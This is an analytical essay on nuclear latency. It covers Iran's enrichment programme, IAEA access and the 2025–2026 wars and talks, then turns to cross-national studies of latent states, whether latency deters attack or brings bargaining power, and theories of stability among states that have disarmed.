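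Iran at first allowed the inspectors some access. In Cairo that September, it agreed to procedures for their return, but it ended the agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran. By February 2026 it had let inspectors into every undamaged site except a power station in the early stages of construction, but it never let them into the bombed sites or reported what had happened to the uranium there. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), issued the day before the next war, recorded that the monthly checks on the highly enriched uranium had been overdue since July 2025.

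Iran argues that no country can run normal inspections under threat of attack. Grossi replied in February that Iran's legal duty to cooperate did not depend on the removal of threats. He has also said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. Iran's argument has some merit, since a precise account of where the uranium is would help anyone planning to bomb or seize it. But it also gives Iran an excuse to put off normal inspections indefinitely, because only Iran decides when the threat has ended.

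### War and negotiation in 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. They had scheduled technical talks in Vienna for the following week, but on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American strikes mainly targeted conventional forces and the leadership, while Israel also hit several nuclear targets. In satellite images, the IAEA saw new damage at Natanz and at a heavy-water plant.

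Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in early April, and on 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes its terms. Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all sanctions. The two sides left enrichment to a final deal, which they gave themselves 60 days to negotiate.

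Fighting resumed within two weeks, after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. In July, American intelligence analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position and that the two countries were stuck between peace and war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal or an extension, and Trump announced "Economic Warfare". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026) found little sign that negotiators had discussed nuclear issues.

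Al-Monitor's *Trump threatens Iran with 'hell' but reveals fresh talks* (2026) reported that officials met again in New York in September, for the first time in months. i24NEWS's *Trump says Iran talks progressing, singles out Pickaxe Mountain as potential target* (2026) reported that by 1 November Trump was describing progress in the talks but also naming Pickaxe Mountain as a site he might bomb. It is a tunnel complex near Natanz that Iran has linked to its enrichment programme. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes it as a possible place for Iran to rebuild its centrifuge programme.

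Less than two weeks later, Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vice-President Vance, who had been involved in the talks, to focus on crime and corruption in American cities. The Arms Control Association judged in *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) that he was unlikely to pursue an agreement or escalate the war. Iran had already declined, for the time being, Vance's offer of direct talks. Its security chief has also ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

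The IAEA reported on 13 November that its only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. It could not verify the stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, and it had seen regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of it. It also could not locate the Isfahan enrichment plant, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. Diplomats believe the plant is inside the same tunnels, according to Reuters. If they are right, Iran may have nearly weapon-grade uranium and a place to enrich it further in one tunnel complex, although nobody outside Iran knows whether the plant has working centrifuges or survived the bombing.

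Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. Two days later Mohammad Javad Larijani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran might enrich to 90 percent for "propulsion systems". This was not an official decision, as Stephen N R points out in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. American and British submarines do run on weapon-grade uranium, but Iran has no nuclear submarines, so the remark looks more like a threat than a plan.

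At the IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's uranium stock (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Without an unbroken record from seals and cameras, inspectors would have to find and measure all the uranium again. Even then, if some was missing, they might struggle to tell whether Iran had hidden it or the bombing had buried it.

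### Whether a short breakout time helped Iran

The 2015 deal is the best evidence from Iran's case that latency brings bargaining power. The United States had insisted for years that Iran stop enriching uranium, but in the deal it accepted a permanent enrichment programme and lifted sanctions in exchange for a longer breakout time. A country with no centrifuges would have had nothing comparable to offer. However, sanctions were also hurting Iran badly, and they may explain the deal just as well as its centrifuges do.

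Iran's second attempt went worse. After 2019 it cut its breakout time to about a week, far below the 2013 level, but got no lasting relief from sanctions. The June 2026 memorandum included a promise to end them, but by then Iran had no enrichment plant known to be working. It could, however, stop shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which was raising prices for American voters. Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the November elections. The strait was probably a more valuable bargaining chip than the uranium, though Iran could still trade the uranium too.

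There is also a good case that Iran's programme invited attack. Both governments that bombed it gave the programme as a reason, and some theories of preventive war predict that a rival will strike before a feared weapon exists. But breakout time does not explain the timing of the attacks well. Iran had been about a week from having enough material for a bomb for roughly three years before Israel struck. Attacking had become less risky more recently, because in 2024 Israel badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences. The same two governments attacked again in February 2026, when Iran's known enrichment capacity was in ruins.

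A short breakout time seems to have given Iran bargaining leverage when the other side was willing to make a deal, and given its enemies a justification for attacking when they were not. It was not enough to cause an attack by itself. Japan has far more weapon-usable material than Iran ever did, but its rivals have not bombed it, presumably because it is an American ally and none of them has spent decades expecting it to attack.

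### Whether the strikes bought time

Before June 2025, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a weapon, including time to enrich the uranium. After the 2025 strikes it raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, and two months of war in 2026 did not change it, according to Ynetnews. On these figures, the 2025 strikes added about six months and the 2026 strikes added none, mainly because Iran still had its uranium, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

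The real setback could be longer. Israel killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and Albright argues that this destroyed practical know-how, though not knowledge. US officials also say Iran's sites would be harder to defend during a dash for a bomb, because the strikes damaged its air defences.

Iran's breakout time could also be much shorter, at least for the enrichment step. Starting from uranium at 60 percent, about 170 IR-6 centrifuges, less than 1 percent of the number Iran lost, could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in 18 days. If Iran has that many in storage, can still reach the uranium and has somewhere to install them, its breakout time is a few weeks. If the uranium is under rubble or the centrifuges are gone, breakout could take many months or longer. Outsiders cannot check any of this, so a single figure for Iran's breakout time is no longer very informative.

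The strikes therefore probably lengthened the time to a weapon, but they made every estimate of it less certain. They also reduced the chance of warning. In early June 2025 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in days, but it would have had to start with material that inspectors regularly checked. An attempt today would probably take longer, but it could happen at an unidentified site, and other governments might learn of it only from their spies or from a test.

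There is still no public evidence that Iran is rushing to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association judged in September that Iran did not appear to be making a concerted effort to rebuild its programme. Almost 18 months have passed since the June 2025 strikes, longer than the year that US intelligence thought a weapon would take. Iran has presumably either chosen not to build one so far or tried and run into difficulties, but outsiders can't tell which from the available evidence.

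### Why the deal failed

The Arms Control Association argues that the 2015 deal worked and that American politics ended it. The record up to 2018 supports this. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and two-thirds of its centrifuges, its breakout time rose to between seven months and a year, and inspectors had more access than before or since. Iran broke the limits only after the United States left the deal.

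The critics' main prediction, that Iran would wait for the limits to expire and then build up its industry legally, was never tested. If everyone had kept to the deal, the cap on centrifuges would have begun to lift in January 2026, and breakout time would now be starting to shrink from about a year, with inspectors still in the plants. That would have become a real problem within a few years, but an easier one to manage than the present one, because governments would have known where the uranium was and could have negotiated an extension.

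The deal's design did make the collapse worse. Iran kept its surplus centrifuges and was allowed to continue some research on better ones, so it could recover quickly once it stopped complying. The two sides could also reverse their concessions at very different speeds. Trump restored American sanctions within months, while Iran took about three years to bring its breakout time down to a week, so Washington had little immediate reason to fear leaving.

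A ratified treaty might have been harder to abandon, but ratification would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where a majority opposed the deal. Obama instead chose an agreement that didn't require ratification. It could survive Senate opposition while he was president, but the United States withdrew 16 months after he left office.

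## What comparisons across latent states show

Japan and Iran have different allies, enemies, governments and treaty records, so comparing just the two can't show why Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants while nobody has bombed Japan's. Political scientists have therefore tried to compare every country that has ever had an enrichment or reprocessing plant. They agree that most of these countries never built a bomb, but disagree about whether having the plants made the countries safer.

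### How many latent states there have been

Comparisons usually start with the Nuclear Latency dataset by Fuhrmann and Tkach, which covers 1939 to 2012. They began with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. They then searched trade journals, IAEA records and other public sources for evidence of such plants in each country. They listed a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and ruled a country out only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued one. This left 31 countries, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons.

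The 31 countries built 241 plants. About 40 percent were laboratory-scale, and about 60 percent had some military purpose. Twenty-one of the countries built at least one plant in secret. The number of working plants peaked at 99 in 1987 and fell sharply when the Soviet Union collapsed, but the number of countries with plants has changed little since the early 1970s.

Later revisions made little difference to these totals. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 plants, and his book *Influence Without Arms* (2024) counts 33 countries. Whitlark and Mehta counted 32. Ten of the 32 built weapons, 17 had a weapons programme but never built a bomb, and only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had a weapons programme. So about two-thirds of latent states never built a bomb, but 84 percent at least started working towards one.

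Even the group of five is doubtful. Fuhrmann (2025) reports in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that in 1973 Spain gave Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, a study showing that it could build a nuclear weapon quickly. This looks more like hedging than an interest in electricity.

The number of latent states also depends heavily on the definition of latency. McKinney's *Reactive Latency* (2019) reports that Stephen Meyer counted 34 using industrial indicators, and that Richard Stoll later counted 48, partly because he assumed that anyone could buy uranium. Mehta and Whitlark's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) used a narrower definition that left out laboratory plants. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) lists five states without nuclear weapons that now enrich uranium: Argentina, Brazil, Germany,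 Japan and the Netherlands.

| Who counted | What made a state latent | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer | Industrial indicators, including uranium deposits | 34 in 1982 |
| Stoll | Similar indicators, with uranium available to all | 48 in 1992 |
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Any enrichment or reprocessing plant | 31 between 1939 and 2012 |
| Mehta and Whitlark | A working plant above laboratory scale, and no nuclear weapons | 22 between 1945 and 2012 |
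| RSIS | Enriching uranium now, and no nuclear weapons | 5 in January 2026 |

Much of the gap between 31 and five comes from countries that closed their plants, including Belgium, Italy, Norway and Spain. Latency can therefore end without a bomb or a crisis.

The "ten out of 31" includes the United States and the Soviet Union, which built their first plants to make bombs, so it doesn't mean that a latent state has a one-in-three chance of building one. North Korea is the only country to have built nuclear weapons after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without them. The treaty accounts for only part of this, because countries that wanted a bomb could stay out of it, as India, Israel and Pakistan did.

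### Kinds of hedging

Counting plants puts the Netherlands and Iran in the same category, so scholars have also tried to classify latent states by what they do with their capability. Levite noted in *Never Say Never Again* that some states hedge while they are still developing the ability to build a bomb, and others hedge after stopping a weapons programme by keeping some capability in case they want to restart it.

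Vipin Narang, in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), divided hedgers by how far they had gone toward a bomb and what was holding them back. A technical hedger has civilian plants that would help it make a bomb but has done little to prepare for one. An insurance hedger wants to be able to build one quickly if a specific event occurs, such as an ally leaving or a rival arming. A hard hedger has done much of the work on a weapon but has not completed it, often because its leaders can't agree whether to do so.

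Narang classified Japan as an insurance hedger and Sweden as a hard hedger. The distinction is useful because it suggests what might end a state's restraint, such as a change in the American alliance for Japan or in the governing party's internal debate for Sweden in the 1950s. The distinction is harder to apply to a state whose internal papers are still secret, since a technical hedger and an insurance hedger can own identical plants.

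### How seven countries used the option

Sweden's defence researchers began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and the country planned heavy-water reactors that could have supplied the plutonium. In the 1950s its military commander asked for a bomb. The governing Social Democrats were divided, so the government kept postponing the decision. Meanwhile, it paid for research on protection against nuclear weapons, which in practice covered much of weapon design. By the mid-1960s many officers also worried that a bomb would use up the money for aircraft and ships. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and in 2012 it sent its last few kilograms of separated plutonium to the United States.

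Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule, and both stayed outside the treaty. Argentina revealed a secret enrichment plant in 1983 and Brazil revealed its own in 1987, each telling the other's president beforehand. The presidents then visited each other's plants. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency whose inspectors from each country check the other's plants, alongside the IAEA. Both later joined the treaty, and both still enrich uranium. This is the clearest case of two rivals staying latent together, though they had already settled their main dispute, over dams on the Paraná river, in 1979.

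South Korea began a weapons programme around 1970, when the United States told it that some American troops would leave. It tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but the sale collapsed after the United States put pressure on both governments and warned South Korea that it was risking American nuclear financing and the alliance.

The United States had to intervene more than once to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons program. Taiwan started the work after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and the United States made it dismantle a reprocessing laboratory in the 1970s. Taiwan quietly resumed the work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been spying for the CIA, fled to the United States. The United States then forced Taiwan to shut down the reactor that could have supplied plutonium for a weapon.

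South Africa had no ally that could protect it or order it to stop. It enriched uranium at its own plant and built six bombs. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and white minority rule was ending, and President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle the weapons. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 but did not disclose the bombs until 1993.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and built a plutonium plant. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its programme in return for sanctions relief and better relations with the United States. Farago describes the deal as a lifeline for a regime that had lost its main economic partners. After the deal broke down and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty, it invited American visitors to see its nuclear plants. The hosts handed a jar of plutonium metal to Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory,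 and said the visitors had now seen North Korea's deterrent. The visitors had not seen a weapon, but North Korea tested one in October 2006.

Technical skill explains these outcomes poorly, since Sweden was far more advanced than North Korea, yet only North Korea built nuclear weapons. American protection explains them better, because Washington could threaten to withdraw it from South Korea and Taiwan but had nothing comparable to withdraw from North Korea. However, it doesn't explain why Sweden, Argentina and Brazil didn't build weapons, as none of them had an American nuclear guarantee.

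The stage at which a government stops may matter more. Fuhrmann argues that states have rarely turned back once their leaders fully committed to a bomb, and that many supposed reversals were by states that had only been hedging. Iraq stopped only after a war and years of intrusive inspections. If this is right, a latent state is much more likely to hold back before it decides to build a bomb than after. This reasoning could be circular, though, because a historian who knows that a programme stopped may be more inclined to conclude that its leaders were never fully committed.

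### Whether latency deters attack

Some leaders have openly used latency as a threat. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. Yugoslavia had only a small reprocessing facility at a research institute outside Belgrade. Nobody attacked, but we can't tell from this whether anyone had planned to.

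Fuhrmann and Tkach tested the idea more systematically. For every ordered pair of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, they recorded whether the first started a military dispute with the second, which could be anything from a threat of force to a full war. They then added latency to an existing statistical model of nuclear weapons and conflict. With the other variables held at their averages, a latent target was nearly 40 percent less likely to face a dispute than one without latency.

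The 40 percent reduction is relative to a small risk. If a typical pair of countries had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dispute in a given year, the reduction would bring it to 0.6 in 1,000. Latent states also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but that result was no longer statistically significant once Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for which states were actively trying to build a bomb. They called their findings preliminary.

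Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark used an expanded version of the same data and found no deterrent effect. According to Malandra's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency by Mehta and Whitlark*, they counted a state as latent only if it had a working plant above laboratory scale on its own soil, and they counted only disputes in which someone died. Their model also accounted for alliances with the United States, regional rivalries, military strength, wealth and type of government. Latent states were no less likely to be targets of fatal disputes, more likely to start them, and more likely to face American sanctions. They concluded that latency attracts coercion, and predicted that it would do Iran more harm than good.

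The wars of 2025 and 2026 seem to support the prediction, but one country's experience can't settle the general question. The failure to find a deterrent effect is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because fatal disputes are rare and only 22 countries qualified as latent. A real but modest benefit could easily go undetected.

Fuhrmann's later work suggests that both pairs of scholars may have been averaging over two different groups. He separated latent states with restrained programmes from those racing for a bomb. A programme counts as unrestrained if the leaders have decided to build a weapon, made it a high priority with broad domestic support, and don't intend to change course. He then used United Nations votes to measure how similar the foreign policies were within pairs of rivals between 1946 and 2010.

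His method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. If two rivals' similarity score rises by five points after one opens an enrichment plant, while the score for comparable rivals without a new plant rises by two, the estimated effect of the plant is three points. Fuhrmann found that similarity between rivals rose by 8 to 12 percent when the newly latent state had a restrained programme, and that the increase lasted at least six years. When the state was racing for a bomb, similarity fell by 10 to 32 percent.

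He reports a similar split for other outcomes. Latent states with restrained programmes had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Unrestrained programmes deterred less reliably and brought arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack. Voting with a rival at the UN is weak evidence that a state won't attack it, so the results on crises and preventive attacks bear more directly on whether latency is safe.

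### Whether latency brings bargaining power

Latent states have often had more to gain from allies than from adversaries. Volpe (2017) points out in *Atomic Leverage* that Japan used its unrestricted civilian nuclear programme to press the United States to return Okinawa, and Italy used its own to seek more military help. Libya, a US adversary, gave up its centrifuges in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief.

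Volpe argues that a state making this kind of threat has to convince the other side that it is able and willing to build a bomb if it doesn't get what it wants, and that it will stop if it does. A state with too little technology can't make the threat believable, but one with too much has trouble making the promise to stop believable and has to give up more to prove that it means it. From the histories of Japan, North Korea and South Korea, Volpe concludes that the best position for bargaining is around the point where a state becomes able to make fissile material.

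Fuhrmann agrees with Volpe that reassurance is essential but thinks that being closer to a bomb is generally better for deterrence, as long as others believe the state will stay where it is. Iran's experience is consistent with both views. Iran got a deal when its breakout time was a couple of months but no lasting relief when it was a week, which fits Volpe's argument. But the United States and Israel also distrusted Iran's intentions, which is Fuhrmann's explanation for why latency fails. Japan is a better test. It has tonnes of separated plutonium and still reassures Washington, which supports Fuhrmann's view, at least for allies.

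Openness also seems to help latent states win cooperation from the United States. Using records of diplomatic events, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) found in *Atomic Ambiguity* that the United States made more cooperative overtures to countries with openly declared laboratory plants, and fewer to countries that tried to keep laboratory or pilot plants secret. They suggest that Washington may be trying to keep the open ones from going further. If so, latency does bring rewards, but some of them are meant to discourage states from building weapons.

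Allies with more advanced capabilities also tend to host more American troops, after a delay. Fuhrmann interprets this as Washington trying harder to reassure a country as it gets closer to a bomb. The troops may equally give Washington more control over that country. Either way, an ally's leverage from latency depends on American opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons. An American president who didn't mind a Japanese or South Korean bomb would have no reason to offer anything to prevent one.

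### Why the studies disagree

Thousands of rows of data can make these studies look more precise than they are. Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai opened in 1977. If 150 other countries could each have challenged Japan, the years from 1977 to 2000 give 3,600 rows in which Japan is a latent target, and all of them result from one country's decision to build one plant. Fuhrmann and Tkach's method allows for repeated observations of the same pair, but it still treats Japan's record with China and its record with Brazil as separate pieces of evidence. There are only about 30 latent states, and far fewer with large plants or serious enemies, so reclassifying a handful of them could change the results.

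Countries that get plants also differ from those that don't in ways that affect their risk of conflict. Whitlark and Mehta found that long-running rivalries, alliances and economic capacity make states more likely to seek latency, and that energy needs generally do not. A country with dangerous neighbours is more likely both to want a plant and to be in a conflict, so latency could appear to cause conflict even if it had no effect. A rich country with a powerful ally can afford a plant and is unlikely to be attacked anyway, which would make latency appear to prevent attacks. Statistical controls can correct only for differences that someone has measured, and nobody has a good measure of how frightened a government was.

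Fuhrmann's before-and-after comparison accounts for differences between states that stay the same over time, but it is less reliable when relations are already improving. Argentina and Brazil settled their main dispute in 1979 and revealed their enrichment plants later, so a comparison that starts when the plants were revealed could attribute to latency an improvement that had already begun. That improvement may even have caused the restraint, since a government on better terms with its neighbour has less reason to rush to build a bomb.

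The measures of latency are crude too. Mehta and Whitlark left out laboratory plants, but their measure still treats a breakout time of a week the same as one of a year. No public dataset can include plants that are still secret.

Rivals' beliefs are the hardest thing to measure. Fuhrmann's theory is about how others perceive a programme, but he had to code what the state was actually doing. He acknowledges that observers can see the same programme differently, even within one government, so he treats his numbers as secondary to his case studies. A leader's reputation may also be of little help in predicting whether a latent state will start disputes. Between 1945 and 2004, hawkish leaders of non-latent states started more disputes than dovish ones, but among latent states the difference disappeared.

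The studies give fairly good reason to think that a secret programme, or one that looks like a race for the bomb, endangers the state that has it. The cases of Iraq and Syria, both of which Israel bombed, support this. It is plausible that an open and restrained programme improves relations, but the evidence for this is weaker. I don't think the statistics show that owning an enrichment plant deters war. The study that found the clearest protective effect also used the loosest definitions of both latency and conflict.

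### Whether latency spreads to rivals

The number of latent states has been roughly flat for 50 years, which is evidence against one state's latency quickly leading others to seek it. But export controls and American pressure held the number down for much of that time, so demand for latency may have been greater than the number suggests.

McKinney tested whether latency spreads between neighbouring countries in an undergraduate thesis at Duke University. Countries next to a state with a commercial-scale plant were more likely to become latent themselves, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. The effect of having a nuclear-armed neighbour was clearer, and was significant in many of the models. Neighbours often share enemies, suppliers and levels of wealth, which could explain some of the pattern without imitation. The thesis therefore gives only modest support for the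 idea, and South Korea and Saudi Arabia are now the cases to watch.

South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour and has a large nuclear power industry, but its enrichment and reprocessing work has never gone beyond the laboratory. Fuhrmann judged in April 2025 that the country could not make enough material for even one bomb. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol suggested that South Korea might need its own nuclear weapons. About three-quarters of South Koreans supported the idea in a poll that year. Three months after Yoon's remarks, South Korea and the United States issued the Washington Declaration, which *Limited Leverage* (Panda and Volpe 2024) describes as an exchange of assurances. South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons, and the United States promised to strengthen its protection of South Korea. An American submarine able to carry nuclear missiles visited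 Busan that July.

So South Korea's threat gained it something even though it had no industrial plant, at an earlier stage than the one Volpe considers best for bargaining. But it gained mostly reassurance. It still needed American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel covered by its nuclear agreement with the United States, and South Korean politicians have long complained that Japan has this consent in advance.

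In November 2025 the United States said in a joint statement that it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. This was a large change from the 1970s, when the United States stopped South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant. But the United States had not yet given permission to start, and South Korea was not among the enriching states that RSIS listed two months later. Even with permission, an industrial plant would take years to build.

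Saudi Arabia is further from a bomb than South Korea but has said more explicitly that it would match a rival. In 2015 it promised to match Iran's enrichment capability, which Volpe sees as an attempt to get a defence treaty and weapons from Washington. In 2018 its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran built a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. Carnegie Endowment's *Playing With Proliferation* (2024) describes both countries' statements as apparent attempts to win concessions from the United States.

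The Saudi government also gives a commercial reason. The country has uranium deposits and plans for power reactors, and in January 2025 its energy minister said it would enrich uranium and sell it. That November the Saudi and American governments announced that they had finished negotiating a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement, but the announcement included no promise that Saudi Arabia could enrich. Saudi Arabia has no power reactor running yet, so it has no immediate need to make its own fuel. Bargaining or hedging therefore explains the hurry better than energy does.

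Other countries have stronger commercial reasons to enrich uranium. RSIS reports that more of them are asking for access to enrichment as they plan small reactors and try to avoid depending on Russia, which has over 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity. Many small reactors will need fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. A country with a stock near the top of that range would have a shorter breakout time, even if it wanted only electricity.

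Doubts about American protection could add to the demand. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) warned that allies were losing confidence in the United States and might seek weapons or the means to make them. *Emerging Nuclear Dynamics in West Asia and Northeast Asia* (Verma, 2026) argues that the strikes on Iran have strengthened the belief that only a nuclear capability can guarantee a regime's survival. But Iran had a nuclear capability when Israel attacked it. A government could just as well conclude that it should skip the latent stage and hide a weapons programme, or stay away from enrichment altogether.

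Latency can also spread more directly, through American nuclear agreements. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation, but secured a promise that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East would get better terms. If the United States lets Saudi Arabia enrich uranium, the Emirates can ask to renegotiate.

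## Theories of stability among states that could all build weapons

If South Korea and Saudi Arabia start enriching uranium, there will be more pairs of rival states that could both build a bomb. There are few historical examples of this, so most work on whether it could be stable is theoretical. Many of the theorists were thinking about disarmament. If the United States, Russia and China scrapped their bombs, they would still know how to make them, and they would become the most capable latent states.

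### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US State Department asked a board of five consultants how to bring atomic energy under international control. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected a treaty that would ban the bomb and rely on inspectors to enforce the ban. A single enrichment plant of a type then in use would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, and good scientists would not want such dreary work. Inspectors also couldn't look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The board's main objection was that governments running their own plants would suspect each other, and suspicion is a reason to start a secret programme.

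The board proposed an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and do all the work it considered dangerous, namely mining, enrichment, making and separating plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, including running power reactors on fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in other isotopes. The board estimated that a government that stole this fuel would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

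This would make cheating much easier to recognise. Under the plan, any uranium mine that didn't belong to the Authority would be illegal, so finding one would be enough of a warning. Inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the mine was for, as they do under an ordinary treaty.

The Authority could not defend its plants against the army of the country they stood in. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed spreading the plants among countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would know that its rivals could seize theirs. It would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. A seizure would therefore warn everyone immediately and give the violator no lasting lead.

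Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Some of the board's technical assumptions have not held up. Enrichment plants in 1946 were enormous, and the board thought they would probably stay that way, though it warned that no law of nature required it. A modern centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary building. Denaturing plutonium also gives less protection than the board hoped, as the American test of reactor-grade plutonium in 1962 showed.

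### Weaponless deterrence

The journalist Jonathan Schell revived the idea without the international agency. In *The Abolition* (1984), he argued that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, so that knowledge could replace the weapons as a deterrent. If one government broke a disarmament treaty, its rivals would rearm too, restoring the balance of terror and leaving the violator with no advantage. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint," he wrote. Schell wanted the treaty to permit agreed preparations for rearming, and he stressed that no country should be able to destroy another's preparations in a first strike.

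The political scientist Michael Mazarr developed a version called "virtual nuclear arsenals" in a 1997 volume he edited. States would take their weapons apart but keep the warheads, missiles and fissile material, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. They would therefore be much closer to a usable weapon than most countries now described as latent.

Christopher Ford, formerly the Bush administration's special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, points out in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010) that the United States already relies partly on its ability to rebuild its arsenal. In 1994 the Clinton administration kept spare warheads in reserve while it cut the number deployed, and by 2010 the Obama administration planned to depend more on factories and less on spares. But the United States still had well over a thousand deployed weapons,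 so this doesn't show that factories alone would deter anyone.

India and Pakistan came closer to a real test of weaponless deterrence. In 1993 James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, said that both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time. They avoided a major war in those years, which is some evidence for the theory, but neither could be sure that the other had not already assembled its bombs. The arrangement lasted about a decade, until both carried out nuclear tests in 1998 and declared themselves nuclear powers.

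### A rearmament race in numbers

Sagan asked whether disarmed states could rearm in five days, five weeks, five months or five years. The time needed to rearm affects some dangers more than others.

Suppose two disarmed rivals each need 90 days to rebuild their weapons. One starts in secret. The other detects this after 30 days, takes another 14 to decide to rebuild, and finishes on day 134. The first state has weapons alone for 44 days. More generally:

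lead = detection delay + decision delay + (second state's rebuild time − first state's rebuild time)

time left to stop the dash = first state's rebuild time − detection delay − decision delay

If both states need the same time to rebuild, the length of that time doesn't affect the first state's lead. If it were lengthened to 365 days for both, the first state would still be the only one with weapons for 44 days. But the second state would have 321 days after its decision, instead of 46, to stop the first state's dash by negotiation, sanctions or force.

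| Case | Rebuild time, first / second state | Detection delay | Lead | Time left to stop the dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts ready for assembly | 14 / 14 days | 30 days | 44 days | none |
| The basic example | 90 / 90 days | 30 days | 44 days | 46 days |
| A slower second state | 90 / 120 days | 30 days | 74 days | 46 days |
| Both slow | 365 / 365 days | 30 days | 44 days | 321 days |
| Both slow, with slower detection | 365 / 365 days | 122 days | 136 days | 229 days |
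| Open seizure of a plant | 365 / 365 days | 0 days | 14 days | 351 days |

Every row allows 14 days for the decision. The first row is close to Mazarr's proposal, and the last is roughly the 1946 plan. In the first row, the first state has weapons 16 days before anyone notices. The fifth row assumes that outsiders notice a dash only when it is a third complete, as in the basic example, however long the dash takes. In that row, slower rebuilding triples the lead but still leaves much more time to intervene.

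Another drawback of longer rebuild times is that they make hidden bombs more valuable. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, feared that disarmed states would hide a few bombs in case others did the same. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, thought this would be easy, since the plutonium for one bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. If a state revealed a hidden stock, its rival would need 14 days to decide and then its full rebuild time to respond. The cheating state would be the only one with weapons for 104 days if rebuilding took 90 days, and for 379 days if it took 365. Whether this drawback outweighs the protection that slow rebuilding gives against a dash depends on how well inspectors can account for old weapons and material.

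Kahn argued that very small arsenals could be less stable than larger ones because a few hidden bombs would matter more. Twenty hidden bombs would add 2 percent to an arsenal of 1,000, but they would be decisive against a country with none.

### Whether rivals would race

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought that nuclear weapons help keep the peace, believed that only finished weapons, not the factories to build them, could deter an attack. An attacker could seize a city before the victim had rebuilt its weapons, and few people would then believe the victim's threat of nuclear war to get the city back. Waltz also doubted that any ally would trust a promise to build a bomb and then use it on the ally's behalf.

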